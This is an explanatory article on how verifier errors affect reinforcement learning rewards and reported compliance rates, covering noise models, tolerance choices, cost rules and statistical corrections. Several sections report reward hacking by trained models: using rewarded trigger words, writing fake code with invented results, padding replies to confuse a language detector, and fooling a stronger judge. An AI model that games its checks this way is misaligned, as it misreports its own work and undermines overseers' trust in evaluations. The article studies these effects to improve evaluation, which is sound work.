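In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A common method then calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it reinforces false passes along with correct ones.

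The damage from a verifier's errors depends on the kind of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response complies. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the prompt or response, as when a verifier rejects every answer that ends with a full stop. Some systematic false passes are learnable, meaning the model can produce their trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

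For random errors, a simple model predicts the effect. Let ρ⁺ be the false-pass rate and ρ⁻ the false-fail rate. A violating response earns ρ⁺ on average and a compliant one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference that training can learn from is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

An error-free verifier has J = 1. The judging model in the earlier MATH-500 comparison has J ≈ 0.5, so it halved the gap between the two models.

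Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share p of wrong responses changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong responses become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below, and the model learns nothing if J is zero. As long as J is positive, noise affects how long training takes but not where it ends. Qwen-2.5-3B, trained to write Python, did switch from improving to worsening as J fell below zero.

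Real training stops after a limited time, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. The type of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the Python model scored 20.8% without verifier errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes.

Some models can learn even when many rewards are wrong at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, giving 0 to right answers and 1 to wrong ones, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen-2.5-7B still climbed from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Training failed when 50% of the rewards were reversed, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts no more than a delay.

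The Qwen result may reflect something particular to Qwen more than the effect of noise. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the same model for phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its score rose to 70.21% before falling, which suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems and only needed to adopt a suitable style. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that the benchmark was in the training data of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given 60% of each problem's text, that model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

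Random errors can affect individual responses or whole groups of responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the other set of programming exercises. Reversing all the test results for 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that errors on individual responses would matter less than errors on whole questions. The comparison by Plesner and colleagues includes only two training runs with individual errors, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

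They also replaced the tests with judging models that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, but only 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the pattern of a verifier's errors separately from their number. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, which a program can check perfectly, and introduced one kind of error at a time into the verifier. An error-free verifier then scored the trained models on new questions.

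| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

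A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score after training by 3.4 points, while one that accepted every response containing the programming word lowered it by 85 points. The second verifier left both models below their scores before training, which were 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling setting used in training.

The two trigger words had different effects because models learned a different habit with each. Models rewarded for the opening word began with it and then mostly did the sum properly. Models rewarded for the programming word wrote something resembling code, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantage that an error-free verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. If the average is positive, the habit goes with correct answers, and training tends to stall at a mediocre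 level. If it is negative, the habit goes with wrong answers. Training then makes the model steadily worse if the trigger is common from the start, while rare triggers tend to disappear. The consistency of the reward also matters. When the verifier rewarded the programming word only half the time, the models stopped relying on it and learned almost normally.

A lenient numerical check can fail in training. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass by about step 50. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so training did little to make the models more exact.

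Making this check stricter made the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues cut the tolerated range in half, so that it covered only answers above the right one or only answers below it. The new verifier accepted only some of the answers the old one had accepted, and it made fewer errors at the start. But it rewarded mistakes in only one direction, which probably pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. The effect was largest for OLMo3-7B. An evaluator therefore can't choose between two training verifiers by comparing their initial error rates.

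These errors were artificial and the task was simple, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern. Verifiers with natural flaws have caused similar failures. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model was trained against a judge that favored certain opening phrases, and 94% of its outputs ended up containing only one such phrase. In another, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The other five did not, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train on.

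A model can also pass a constraint check while answering badly, which the verifier's error rates don't measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found that models trained on checks like those in IFBench tend to satisfy the constraints but give poor answers. If a prompt bans commas, for example, the verifier correctly passes a useless reply that contains none. The problem is the specification, which rewards meeting the constraint and ignores the rest of the request.

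### Weak tests that did little harm

Some errors that a model could seemingly learn to exploit are harmless, at least in small experiments. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP exercises, one with the original tests (about three per exercise) and the other with an extended suite (about 105 per exercise). The original tests passed many programs that the extended suite rejected, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out exercises, though, the version trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance along with the analysis.

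Only about half of these false passes were programs with real bugs. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Two other small models gave similar results.

This is probably because each weak test suite let through a different mistake. A program that wrongly passes one exercise gets no reward on the next, unlike a trigger word, which is rewarded on every question. Larger models or longer training might still find a habit that works across exercises, and Zhang makes no claim beyond models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

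Developers can look for such weaknesses before training by fuzzing the verifier or checking the untrained model's outputs. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed only the weak tests. This count predicted fairly well which exercises would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80), but not how much harm they would do.

### What false fails teach

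A false fail gives a compliant response the same reward as a violation. If the checker fails every compliant response in a group, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's natural false fails raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

When a verifier wrongly rejects correct answers because of their format, the model can learn to avoid that format. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing a common mark for setting out equations. The models stopped using the mark and finished within half a point of the score from normal training. A more extreme verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models solved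 the problems, but in formats a user would not have wanted.

Such habits can make a model look more compliant when its compliance hasn't changed. Suppose a model complies 80% of the time and the verifier wrongly fails a fifth of its compliant responses because of their format. The observed rate is 64%. If training teaches the model nothing except to use the format the verifier expects, the observed rate rises to 80%.

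### Scoring a trained model

False passes can distort a score even more when a model can learn to trigger them. Suppose a model complies 60% of the time and the verifier passes 2% of its violations, giving an observed compliance rate of 60.8%. After training, the model still complies 60% of the time, but half of its violations now have a feature that makes the verifier pass them. The observed rate rises to about 80%, and an evaluator who relied on the old 2% error rate would conclude that nearly all of those passes were genuine.

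Evaluators should score a trained model with a verifier that wasn't used in its training. Lv and colleagues did this on open-ended tasks, training with a reward model but using GPT-4o and human reviewers to compare the results. For constraints that a program can check, the test should also include types of constraint absent from training. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench for this purpose.

A second verifier may share the first one's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against one judge that also learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers had treated as the standard. Evaluators therefore still need a hand-labelled sample.

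That sample should come from the trained model's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false passes and false fails separately at the start and end of training, and naming the verifier used for evaluation separately from the one used for training. They consider it well supported that error rates grow during training for judges without reference answers, but still largely a hypothesis for checkers that have them. In one study they cite, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a stronger judge showed no such trend.

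Occasionally using an error-free verifier during training doesn't remove the need for new labels. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse caused by the programming word, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so the flawed verifier still passed nearly all their remaining mistakes.

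## Choosing how much tolerance to allow

Widening a check's tolerance removes some false fails and adds some false passes. The right tolerance depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. Programmers who test machine-learning software have studied a similar choice, because their programs can give slightly different results each time they run.

### Bounds for programs with random results

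A test of such a program typically runs it and checks a measure of quality against a fixed bound. If the bound is too tight, a correct program sometimes fails by chance, and if it is too loose, a faulty program passes.

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, presented a tool that sets the bound for a chosen rate of false alarms. One of their examples is a test that draws random samples and measures how far their distribution is from the right one. The test required a distance below 0.1 and failed 17 times in 500 runs of the same code. The tool found a new bound in four steps:

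1. Run the test 100 times and record the distances.
2. Keep only the distances above a threshold T, which the tool picks with statistical tests.
3. Fit a curve to the amounts by which these distances exceed T.
4. Use the curve to find the distance that a correct run would exceed only once in 1,000 runs.

The curve is a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the extreme values of many random quantities. For a distance above T, the probability that it exceeds T by at most y is

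G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly large values become rarer. The resulting bound was 0.2. The largest distance in the recorded runs was about 0.15, but using that as the bound would give no assurance about later runs. A million further runs confirmed the estimate. Allowing only one false alarm in 10,000 would have raised the bound to 0.3, which the researchers considered too extreme.

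If ξ is clearly above zero, the calculated bound can be too wide to be useful. The tool can then base the bound on the largest values observed, or set the test to rerun after a failure. A test that fails a correct program 10% of the time will fail it three times in a row 0.1% of the time. But rerunning the test also gives a faulty program more chances to pass, just as repeated drafts give a bad answer more chances to be accepted by a judging model.

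The researchers tried the tool on 35 tests that sometimes failed by chance, and it proposed fixes for 28. It calculated a bound from the curve for 17 of them, used observed extremes for 2 and recommended repeat runs for 9. In the other 7 tests, the existing bound was looser than the one the tool calculated.

Xia, Dutta and colleagues, in *FASER*, object that this method reduces false alarms without measuring how many faults the looser bound misses. Their own tool counts both errors. It plants faults in the program, runs each faulty version 100 times, and chooses the bound θ that maximises

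α · p(θ) + (1 − α) · f(θ)

where p is the probability that the correct program passes, f is the average probability that the test catches a planted fault, and α sets the weight of each. The tool excludes any bound that would pass the correct program less than 99% of the time.

One test in the study checks a program that tries to trick a model into changing its answers. The developers required that fewer than 50% of the answers stay the same, but no more than 24% did in any run of the correct program.

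| Bound | Correct program passes | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (developers' choice) | 100% | 77% |
| 0.29 (the tool's choice) | 99% | 88% |
| 0.18 | 84% | 95% |

The tool flagged 23 of 87 bounds as too loose, meaning that a tighter bound would catch at least 5 percentage points more of the planted faults. Tightening those 23 bounds raised the average share of faults caught from 36% to 52%. Developers of one library said they had chosen loose bounds because investigating false alarms had wasted their time.

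These studies don't show whether programmers usually set bounds too tight or too loose, because Dutta and colleagues selected tests that sometimes failed by chance, while Xia and colleagues excluded such tests.

*GAssert* (Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that rewrites assertions in Java programs. It prioritizes avoiding false alarms because each one leads to laborious debugging. Among the versions of an assertion that raise no false alarms on the available test cases, the tool picks the one that misses the fewest planted faults. In one example, a function rounds a number x down, and the assertion requires x to be greater than the result, which raises a false alarm whenever x is already a whole number. The tool removed the false alarms by changing the condition to "greater than or equal to", and caught more faults by adding that x must be less than the result plus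 one. Across 34 Java methods, it reduced missed faults by 40% on average.

This priority makes sense when a person has to investigate every alarm and other tests are likely to catch a missed fault. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adopts a similar priority because models rarely produce valid solutions to very hard problems, so wrongly rejecting one is a serious loss. The paper sets a limit on false fails, such as 5%, and within that limit filters out as many invalid solutions as possible before experts read the rest. In one experiment, a judging model assessed each solution 64 times. Requiring more rejections before discarding a solution kept more valid ones but also let more invalid ones through.

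### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Both tools for setting bounds assume that the current program is correct and that all its normal results are acceptable. But evaluators have no model whose responses always comply. If they set the bound for "about 200 words" from the lengths a model writes, and the model often writes 260, the check will accept 260.

In a similar case, one test allowed two results to differ by 0.00001, and Dutta and colleagues' tool proposed a bound of 3.27, more than 300,000 times as wide. The developers investigated and found a real bug. To avoid a tolerance wide enough to hide errors, an evaluator should set it from responses that people have judged compliant.

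A correct program may exceed its bound by chance once in 1,000 runs, but if a model reveals a customer's address once in 1,000 responses, that response is still a violation. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) first checks whether each run of an agent is acceptable, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the agent succeeds often enough. This test can return pass, fail or inconclusive, and it needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. Compliance evaluators likewise have to decide separately how far one response may deviate and how often the model may break the constraint.

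Planted faults are also only a rough guide to real ones, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, so the false-pass rate used to choose a tolerance should come from hand-labelled model responses where possible.

### The cost rule

With estimates of both error rates at each tolerance, an evaluator can choose the tolerance with the lowest expected cost per response:

(cost of a false pass × false-pass rate × share non-compliant) + (cost of a false fail × false-fail rate × share compliant)

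This is the standard approach in cost-sensitive learning, which studies decisions where some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out the theory.

Suppose a magazine asks a model for summaries of "about 200 words". Its editors read a large sample and decide that 80% are an acceptable length. They are more flexible about some articles than others, so no single range of word counts matches all their decisions. In this invented example, each false fail carries a penalty of one unit, and the last two columns show the total penalty per 100 summaries.

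| Tolerance | Accepted range | False passes | False fails | Cost if both errors cost the same | Cost if a false pass costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0% | 40% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 5% | 190–210 | 2% | 12% | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 180–220 | 8% | 3% | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| 20% | 160–240 | 30% | 1% | 6.8 | 60.8 |

If false passes and false rejections are equally bad, a 10% tolerance is best. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false rejection, 5% is best. Requiring exactly 200 words would avoid every false pass but reject 32 good summaries in every 100.

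The editors need only a rough estimate of how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail. The 10% tolerance is best if a false pass is between about 0.4 and 6 times as bad, and the 5% tolerance is best if it is between 6 and 56 times as bad. A passage quoted in *Cost Curves* (2006) makes the same point about choosing between two classifiers, saying that it can be enough to know which side of the crossing point the estimate falls on.

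Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and shares affect the choice only through their products. Suppose a false pass costs ten times as much as a false fail, but only 2.4% of summaries are non-compliant instead of 20%. The two changes almost cancel out, so the 10% tolerance is best again if the error rates stay the same.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 5 responses in 1,000 break a constraint, and a verifier catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, or about 20. Four in five of its 25 flags are then wrong, and it measures a violation rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 0.5%. If 200 of the 1,000 responses broke the constraint, the same verifier would flag 216, and only 16 of those flags would be wrong.

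In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found the same problem in checkers that look for fabricated or inaccurate references in academic papers. The table shows three of the language models they tested. The last column applies if 2% of references are bad, a rate they consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Checker | Bad references passed | Good references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
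|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 15.4% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9% | 70.2% | 3% |

A checker with less reliable flags can be the better choice if it misses fewer bad references. If 20 of 1,000 references were bad, Gemini would miss about 10 of them and wrongly flag 49 good ones, while Claude would miss about 2 and wrongly flag 151. Claude is then the better choice if missing a bad reference does more than about 12 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a good one. If 20% of references were bad, Claude would be slightly better even when both errors did equal harm. These comparisons leave out the 3% of references on which Gemini gave no verdict.

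Reviewers' time can matter as much as cost. Claude would produce about 169 flags per 1,000 references and Gemini about 59, so a conference with time to check only 60 could check only about a third of Claude's flags.

A check can also leave uncertain cases to a person. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) first searches the web for more evidence. If the judging model is still uncertain, the system flags the case for human review. The evaluator chooses a maximum error rate, and the system sets the uncertainty threshold so that the error rate among the verdicts it doesn't flag is very likely to stay within that maximum. Lowering the maximum can leave more cases for people to review.

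A better check can reduce both errors. In one design by Kim and colleagues, a rule-based tool handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can look up the reference. This combination missed 1.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. The researchers developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper limit on performance.

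### Tolerance for four uses

For a safety claim, such as "this support assistant almost never gives legal advice", a false pass hides a violation, while a false fail takes a reviewer a few minutes to correct. The check should therefore be strict, and a person should read every flagged response. In the example with five violations in 1,000 responses, the reviewer would read 25 responses to remove 20 mistaken flags. Reading the flagged responses won't uncover violations that the check missed, so the evaluator also needs to label a sample of passes by hand.

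How strict a check should be depends on the capability claim it supports. If a developer claims that a model can follow complicated instructions, success on a strict check is better evidence because false passes exaggerate the model's ability. Failure on a lenient check is better evidence for an evaluator's claim that a model can't do something, since false fails make the model look weaker than it is. Most of the verifier defects described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* rejected correct work and could have supported a false claim that models couldn't do the tasks.

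For a ranking, the gap between models' scores matters more than the scores themselves. If a verifier has the same error rates for every model, it multiplies the true gap between any two by 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. With the rates from the magazine example, a 10% tolerance preserves the gap best. It shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 8.9 points, compared with 6.0 with no tolerance, 8.6 with 5% and 6.9 with 20%. The order can still be wrong if the error rates differ between models, so an evaluator should measure the rates separately for models with close scores and check whether their order holds at nearby tolerances.

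For a training reward, the cost rule is less reliable because the model may learn to trigger the verifier's errors, which changes the error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that some researchers put avoiding false passes first, while others recommend minimising the sum of the two error rates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* considers false passes the greater danger because they are more directly connected to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. But the weak tests that Zhang studied did little harm even though they passed many wrong programs.

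A sensible starting point is a strict check with targeted exceptions. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that keeps a rule-based check and has a small model review only the answers that the check rejects. This raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, although the study didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted. A more accurate verifier doesn't guarantee a similar gain in training. Another verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

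The direction of the tolerance also matters in training. Accepting 200 to 220 words is stricter than accepting 180 to 220. But like the one-sided numerical tolerances that Egashira and colleagues tested, it could teach a model to err in one direction.

### Constraints where any deviation is a breach

Tolerance is appropriate when a small deviation does little or no harm. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* includes tasks that meet this condition and tasks that don't. A program that simulates a circuit may differ slightly from the reference values. But a ledger that is one cent out does not balance, so the verifier for the accounting program stores amounts as whole numbers of cents and allows no discrepancy.

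Allowing some cases to fail can be equally inappropriate. For example, the same benchmark gave full marks even though one circuit was provably wrong. A percentage threshold suits numerical agreement, but not checks where a single failure proves an error.

Even when a constraint allows no deviation, the verifier may need to ignore some differences in the text. An accounting check can treat "1000.00" and "1,000.00" as the same amount without accepting a wrong amount. If a model must not reveal a password, a search for the exact password will miss it when the model writes it with a space between each letter. Removing spaces from both the password and the model's output before comparing them makes the check stricter, because it catches more violations.

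### Strict by default, lenient by default, or both

Some evaluators can't estimate the costs, or publish results that other people will use for different purposes. They need a default.

The main argument for a strict default is that false passes are harder to notice than false fails. A developer whose model fails has a reason to read the response and object, but few people investigate a pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* calls false passes silent errors. A strict check can still make them: the paper's strict verifier accepted no wrong answers among the generated cases, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove it never will. A strict default also leaves more false fails, which can unfairly lower the scores of models that use an unexpected format.

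The argument for a lenient default is strongest for rule-based checks of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another study they cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86–93% of all right answers. For general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of right answers. Leniency would therefore help such checks more than it would harm them. This argument doesn't apply to weak test suites or to judging models that already accept too much. Even for rule-based checks, fixing the cause of the false fails, such as a notation the program can't read, is better than accepting a wider range of answers.

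Reporting both a strict and a lenient score shows how much the result depends on tolerance. The true rate may still lie outside that range, and somebody still has to choose one score for a training reward or a release decision. Readers also need each check's error rates, because a combined measure can hide important differences. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compliant cases accepted and the share of violations rejected. A verifier with 2% false passes and 12% false fails has a balanced accuracy of 93%, and so does one with 12% false passes and 2% false fails. If 20% of responses are non-compliant and a false pass does ten times as much harm as a false fail, the second verifier's errors do almost twice as much harm as the first's.

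When the strict and lenient checks are both easy to run, evaluators should report both results and name one as the main result. If they don't know how much harm each kind of error would do, the main check should be the one whose likely errors count against the claim they want to make.

### Fixing the tolerance in advance

In the magazine example, the share of summaries that pass is 48.0% with no tolerance, 70.8% with 5%, 79.2% with 10% and 85.2% with 20%. As with counting conventions, an evaluator should settle the tolerance before anyone sees the results of the models being tested:

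1. Collect responses from models outside the comparison and have people label them.
2. Estimate both error rates at several tolerances, and write down the assumed costs and share of compliant responses.
3. Choose one tolerance for all the tested models, and record it with the verifier's version and the score that will be the main result.
4. Run the tests, then measure the error rates on a new labelled sample without changing the tolerance.

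Researchers can make such a commitment public by preregistering their plan. Zhang preregistered a repeat of the experiment on weak tests, fixing the design before any data existed from the two added model families.

An evaluator who finds a bug after the results are in should correct it for every model and publish the scores before and after. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* has a useful rule for such repairs. The researchers rescore the existing runs if the instructions to the model stay the same, and run the task again if the repair adds information to the instructions.

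A tolerance can also become outdated. After Xia and colleagues tightened one test's bound, later changes to the program shifted its normal results and caused test failures, so the developers adjusted the bound. If an evaluator changes the tolerance because of a new kind of model, the older models' saved responses need rescoring with the new tolerance before anyone compares the old and new models.

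## From verdicts to a reported compliance rate

The verifier gives each response a verdict for each constraint. To report a compliance rate, an evaluator has to combine these verdicts and allow for the verifier's errors.

### Prompts with several constraints

When a prompt contains several constraints, most benchmarks pass a response only if it passes the check for every one, so small error rates compound. Suppose a prompt has three constraints and each check wrongly fails 3% of compliant responses. If the errors are independent, a fully compliant response passes all three checks with probability 0.97³ ≈ 0.913, and 8.7% of such responses fail. The table shows how this share grows with the number of constraints.

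| Constraints in the prompt | Compliant responses rejected, 1% false fails per check | Compliant responses rejected, 3% false fails per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.6% |

The loss is smaller if the checks tend to fail the same responses, for instance because unusual formatting confuses all of them.

A benchmark that keeps adding instructions to a prompt can therefore show a decline in compliance even if the model follows every instruction. In the benchmark by Anand and Chattaraj, most verifiers have 15 to 31 labels, which is usually too few to reveal a false-fail rate of 1%. That rate could lower a perfect model's score by 18 points on prompts with 20 instructions.

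False passes become rarer as constraints are added, because a response that breaks two constraints passes only if both violations go undetected. If each of the three checks also passes 5% of violations, a response that breaks one constraint passes 4.7% of the time, and one that breaks two passes 0.2% of the time. The combined verifier is thus stricter than its parts. An instruction-level score like IFEval's counts each constraint separately, which avoids multiplying the error rates, but it doesn't show how many responses met every requirement.

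### Pass or fail, or partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring can also distort a model's progress. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models had improved gradually, and that the scoring made the gains look abrupt. If a response must meet ten independent constraints, a model that meets each one 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% per constraint it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%.

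Two recent studies of whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, the text they write before an answer, show how much the scoring rule matters. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored each piece of reasoning as 1 or 0, and all six models scored 0 when told to reason entirely in capital letters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) set a similar task but scored the share of letters that were capitals, and its twelve models scored from 0.03 to 0.82. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 in the first study and 0.15 in the second. The prompts and questions also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

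A partial score needs a baseline. Ordinary English contains some capitals, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.03 on this task with or without the instruction, so a score of 0.03 shows no compliance. Pass rates can need a baseline too. Kwon and colleagues set their word limits so that 20% of a model's reasoning would fall under the limit without any instruction, and they treat a 20% pass rate as a sign that the model ignored the limit.

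An average of partial scores also doesn't show how compliance is spread across responses. Qwen3.6-27B's score of 0.75 for capitals could mean that three-quarters of its responses were entirely in capitals, or that every response was three-quarters capitals. Someone who needs text entirely in capitals could use most of the responses in the first case and none in the second.

Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit on six of their eight tasks. The other two, avoiding a certain word and avoiding the first person, were all or nothing. One slip in 200 sentences therefore reduces a model's score to zero for avoiding the first person, but lowers it by only half a point out of 100 on a task that requires a marker at the start of each sentence. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82 for capitals and 0.00 for avoiding a word.

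The researchers found that models which did well on the six tasks tended to do badly on the other two, and they suggest that the two groups of tasks require different abilities. Since the groups also use different scoring rules, some of the contrast may come from the scoring. An average over all eight tasks would mix the two kinds of score.

Partial credit makes sense when each requirement met helps the user, as with a summary that covers nine of ten required points. It doesn't suit a JSON file that a program must read, because one misplaced bracket makes the whole file unreadable.

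### Correcting the rate

Suppose an evaluator has chosen pass-or-fail scoring and knows how often the verifier errs. Let t be the true compliance rate, r the observed rate, f the false-pass rate and n the false-fail rate. The responses that pass are the compliant ones that the verifier doesn't wrongly fail, plus the violating ones that it wrongly passes:

r = t(1 − n) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives

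t = (r − f) / (1 − f − n)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as judges. The correction's denominator is J, which determines how much a model can learn from a verifier with random errors.

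Suppose 93.5% of a model's responses comply, and an evaluator scores them with a strict check and a lenient one.

| Check | False passes | False fails | Observed rate | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 12% | 82.3% | (0.82345 − 0.01) / 0.87 = 93.5% |
| Lenient | 30% | 1% | 94.5% | (0.94515 − 0.30) / 0.69 = 93.5% |

The lenient check seems more accurate before correction only because its two kinds of error almost cancel at this compliance rate. They cancel exactly when t = f / (f + n), which is 96.8% for this check. If the model complied 60% of the time, the lenient check would report 71.4% and the strict one 53.2%, so the strict check would be closer.

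The correction can also give a negative compliance rate, which is impossible. This would happen if the lenient check passed only 25% of responses, because it wrongly passes 30% of non-compliant responses and so should pass about 30% even if none comply. A negative result means that either the sample is small or the error rates don't apply to this model.

The error rates must also be measured on the same kind of verdict as the score. To correct a prompt-level score, an evaluator needs to know how often the combined check is wrong about whole responses. The evaluator can calculate this from the error rates for single constraints only if the errors are independent.

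### Uncertainty from the labels

Evaluators estimate f and n from hand-labelled responses, so the corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² n(1 − n)/m₁] / (1 − f − n)²

Here N is the number of responses that only the verifier scored, m₀ is the number of labelled responses that break the constraint, and m₁ is the number that meet it. The first term shrinks as the verifier scores more responses, which usually requires few resources. The other two terms shrink only as people label more responses. Dividing by the square of J magnifies all three terms, so a poor verifier gives a wide interval.

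*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows another way to carry this uncertainty into the result. The study used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

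1. Draw a new sample of the 82 papers, with repeats allowed, and calculate the observed rate.
2. Draw new error rates from the range of values that the labelled pairs make plausible.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for uncertainty about the error rates, but the method still assumes that the judge errs at the same rates across all pairs.

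**Prediction-powered inference** corrects the verifier's pass rate without estimating f and n separately. It subtracts the pass rate from the labelled compliance rate on a sample, then adds the difference to the pass rate on the full set. Suppose the strict check passes 82.3% of a large set. In a random sample of 200 labelled responses, it passes 164 (82.0%), but people find that 187 comply (93.5%). The check is 11.5 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 82.3 + 11.5 = 93.8%.

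A tuned version decides how much weight to give the verifier:

estimate = labelled compliance rate + λ × (pass rate on the large set − pass rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, while setting λ = 0 ignores the verifier and uses only the labels. The tuned method picks the λ that gives the narrowest interval. This λ is close to 0 when the verifier does little better than chance.

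The next table compares the methods on the earlier example, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The calculations are for 1,000 responses that have only verdicts and another 200, chosen at random, that people also label. Only about 13 of those 200 would break the constraint, so the figures are rough.

| Method | 95% margin with the strict check | 95% margin with the lenient check |
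|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.7 points | ±3.7 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points | ±2.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than counting the labels, even though it uses 1,000 more responses. The lenient check gives narrower intervals than the strict one despite its 30% false-pass rate, because nearly all the responses comply, so uncertainty about the false-fail rate matters most.

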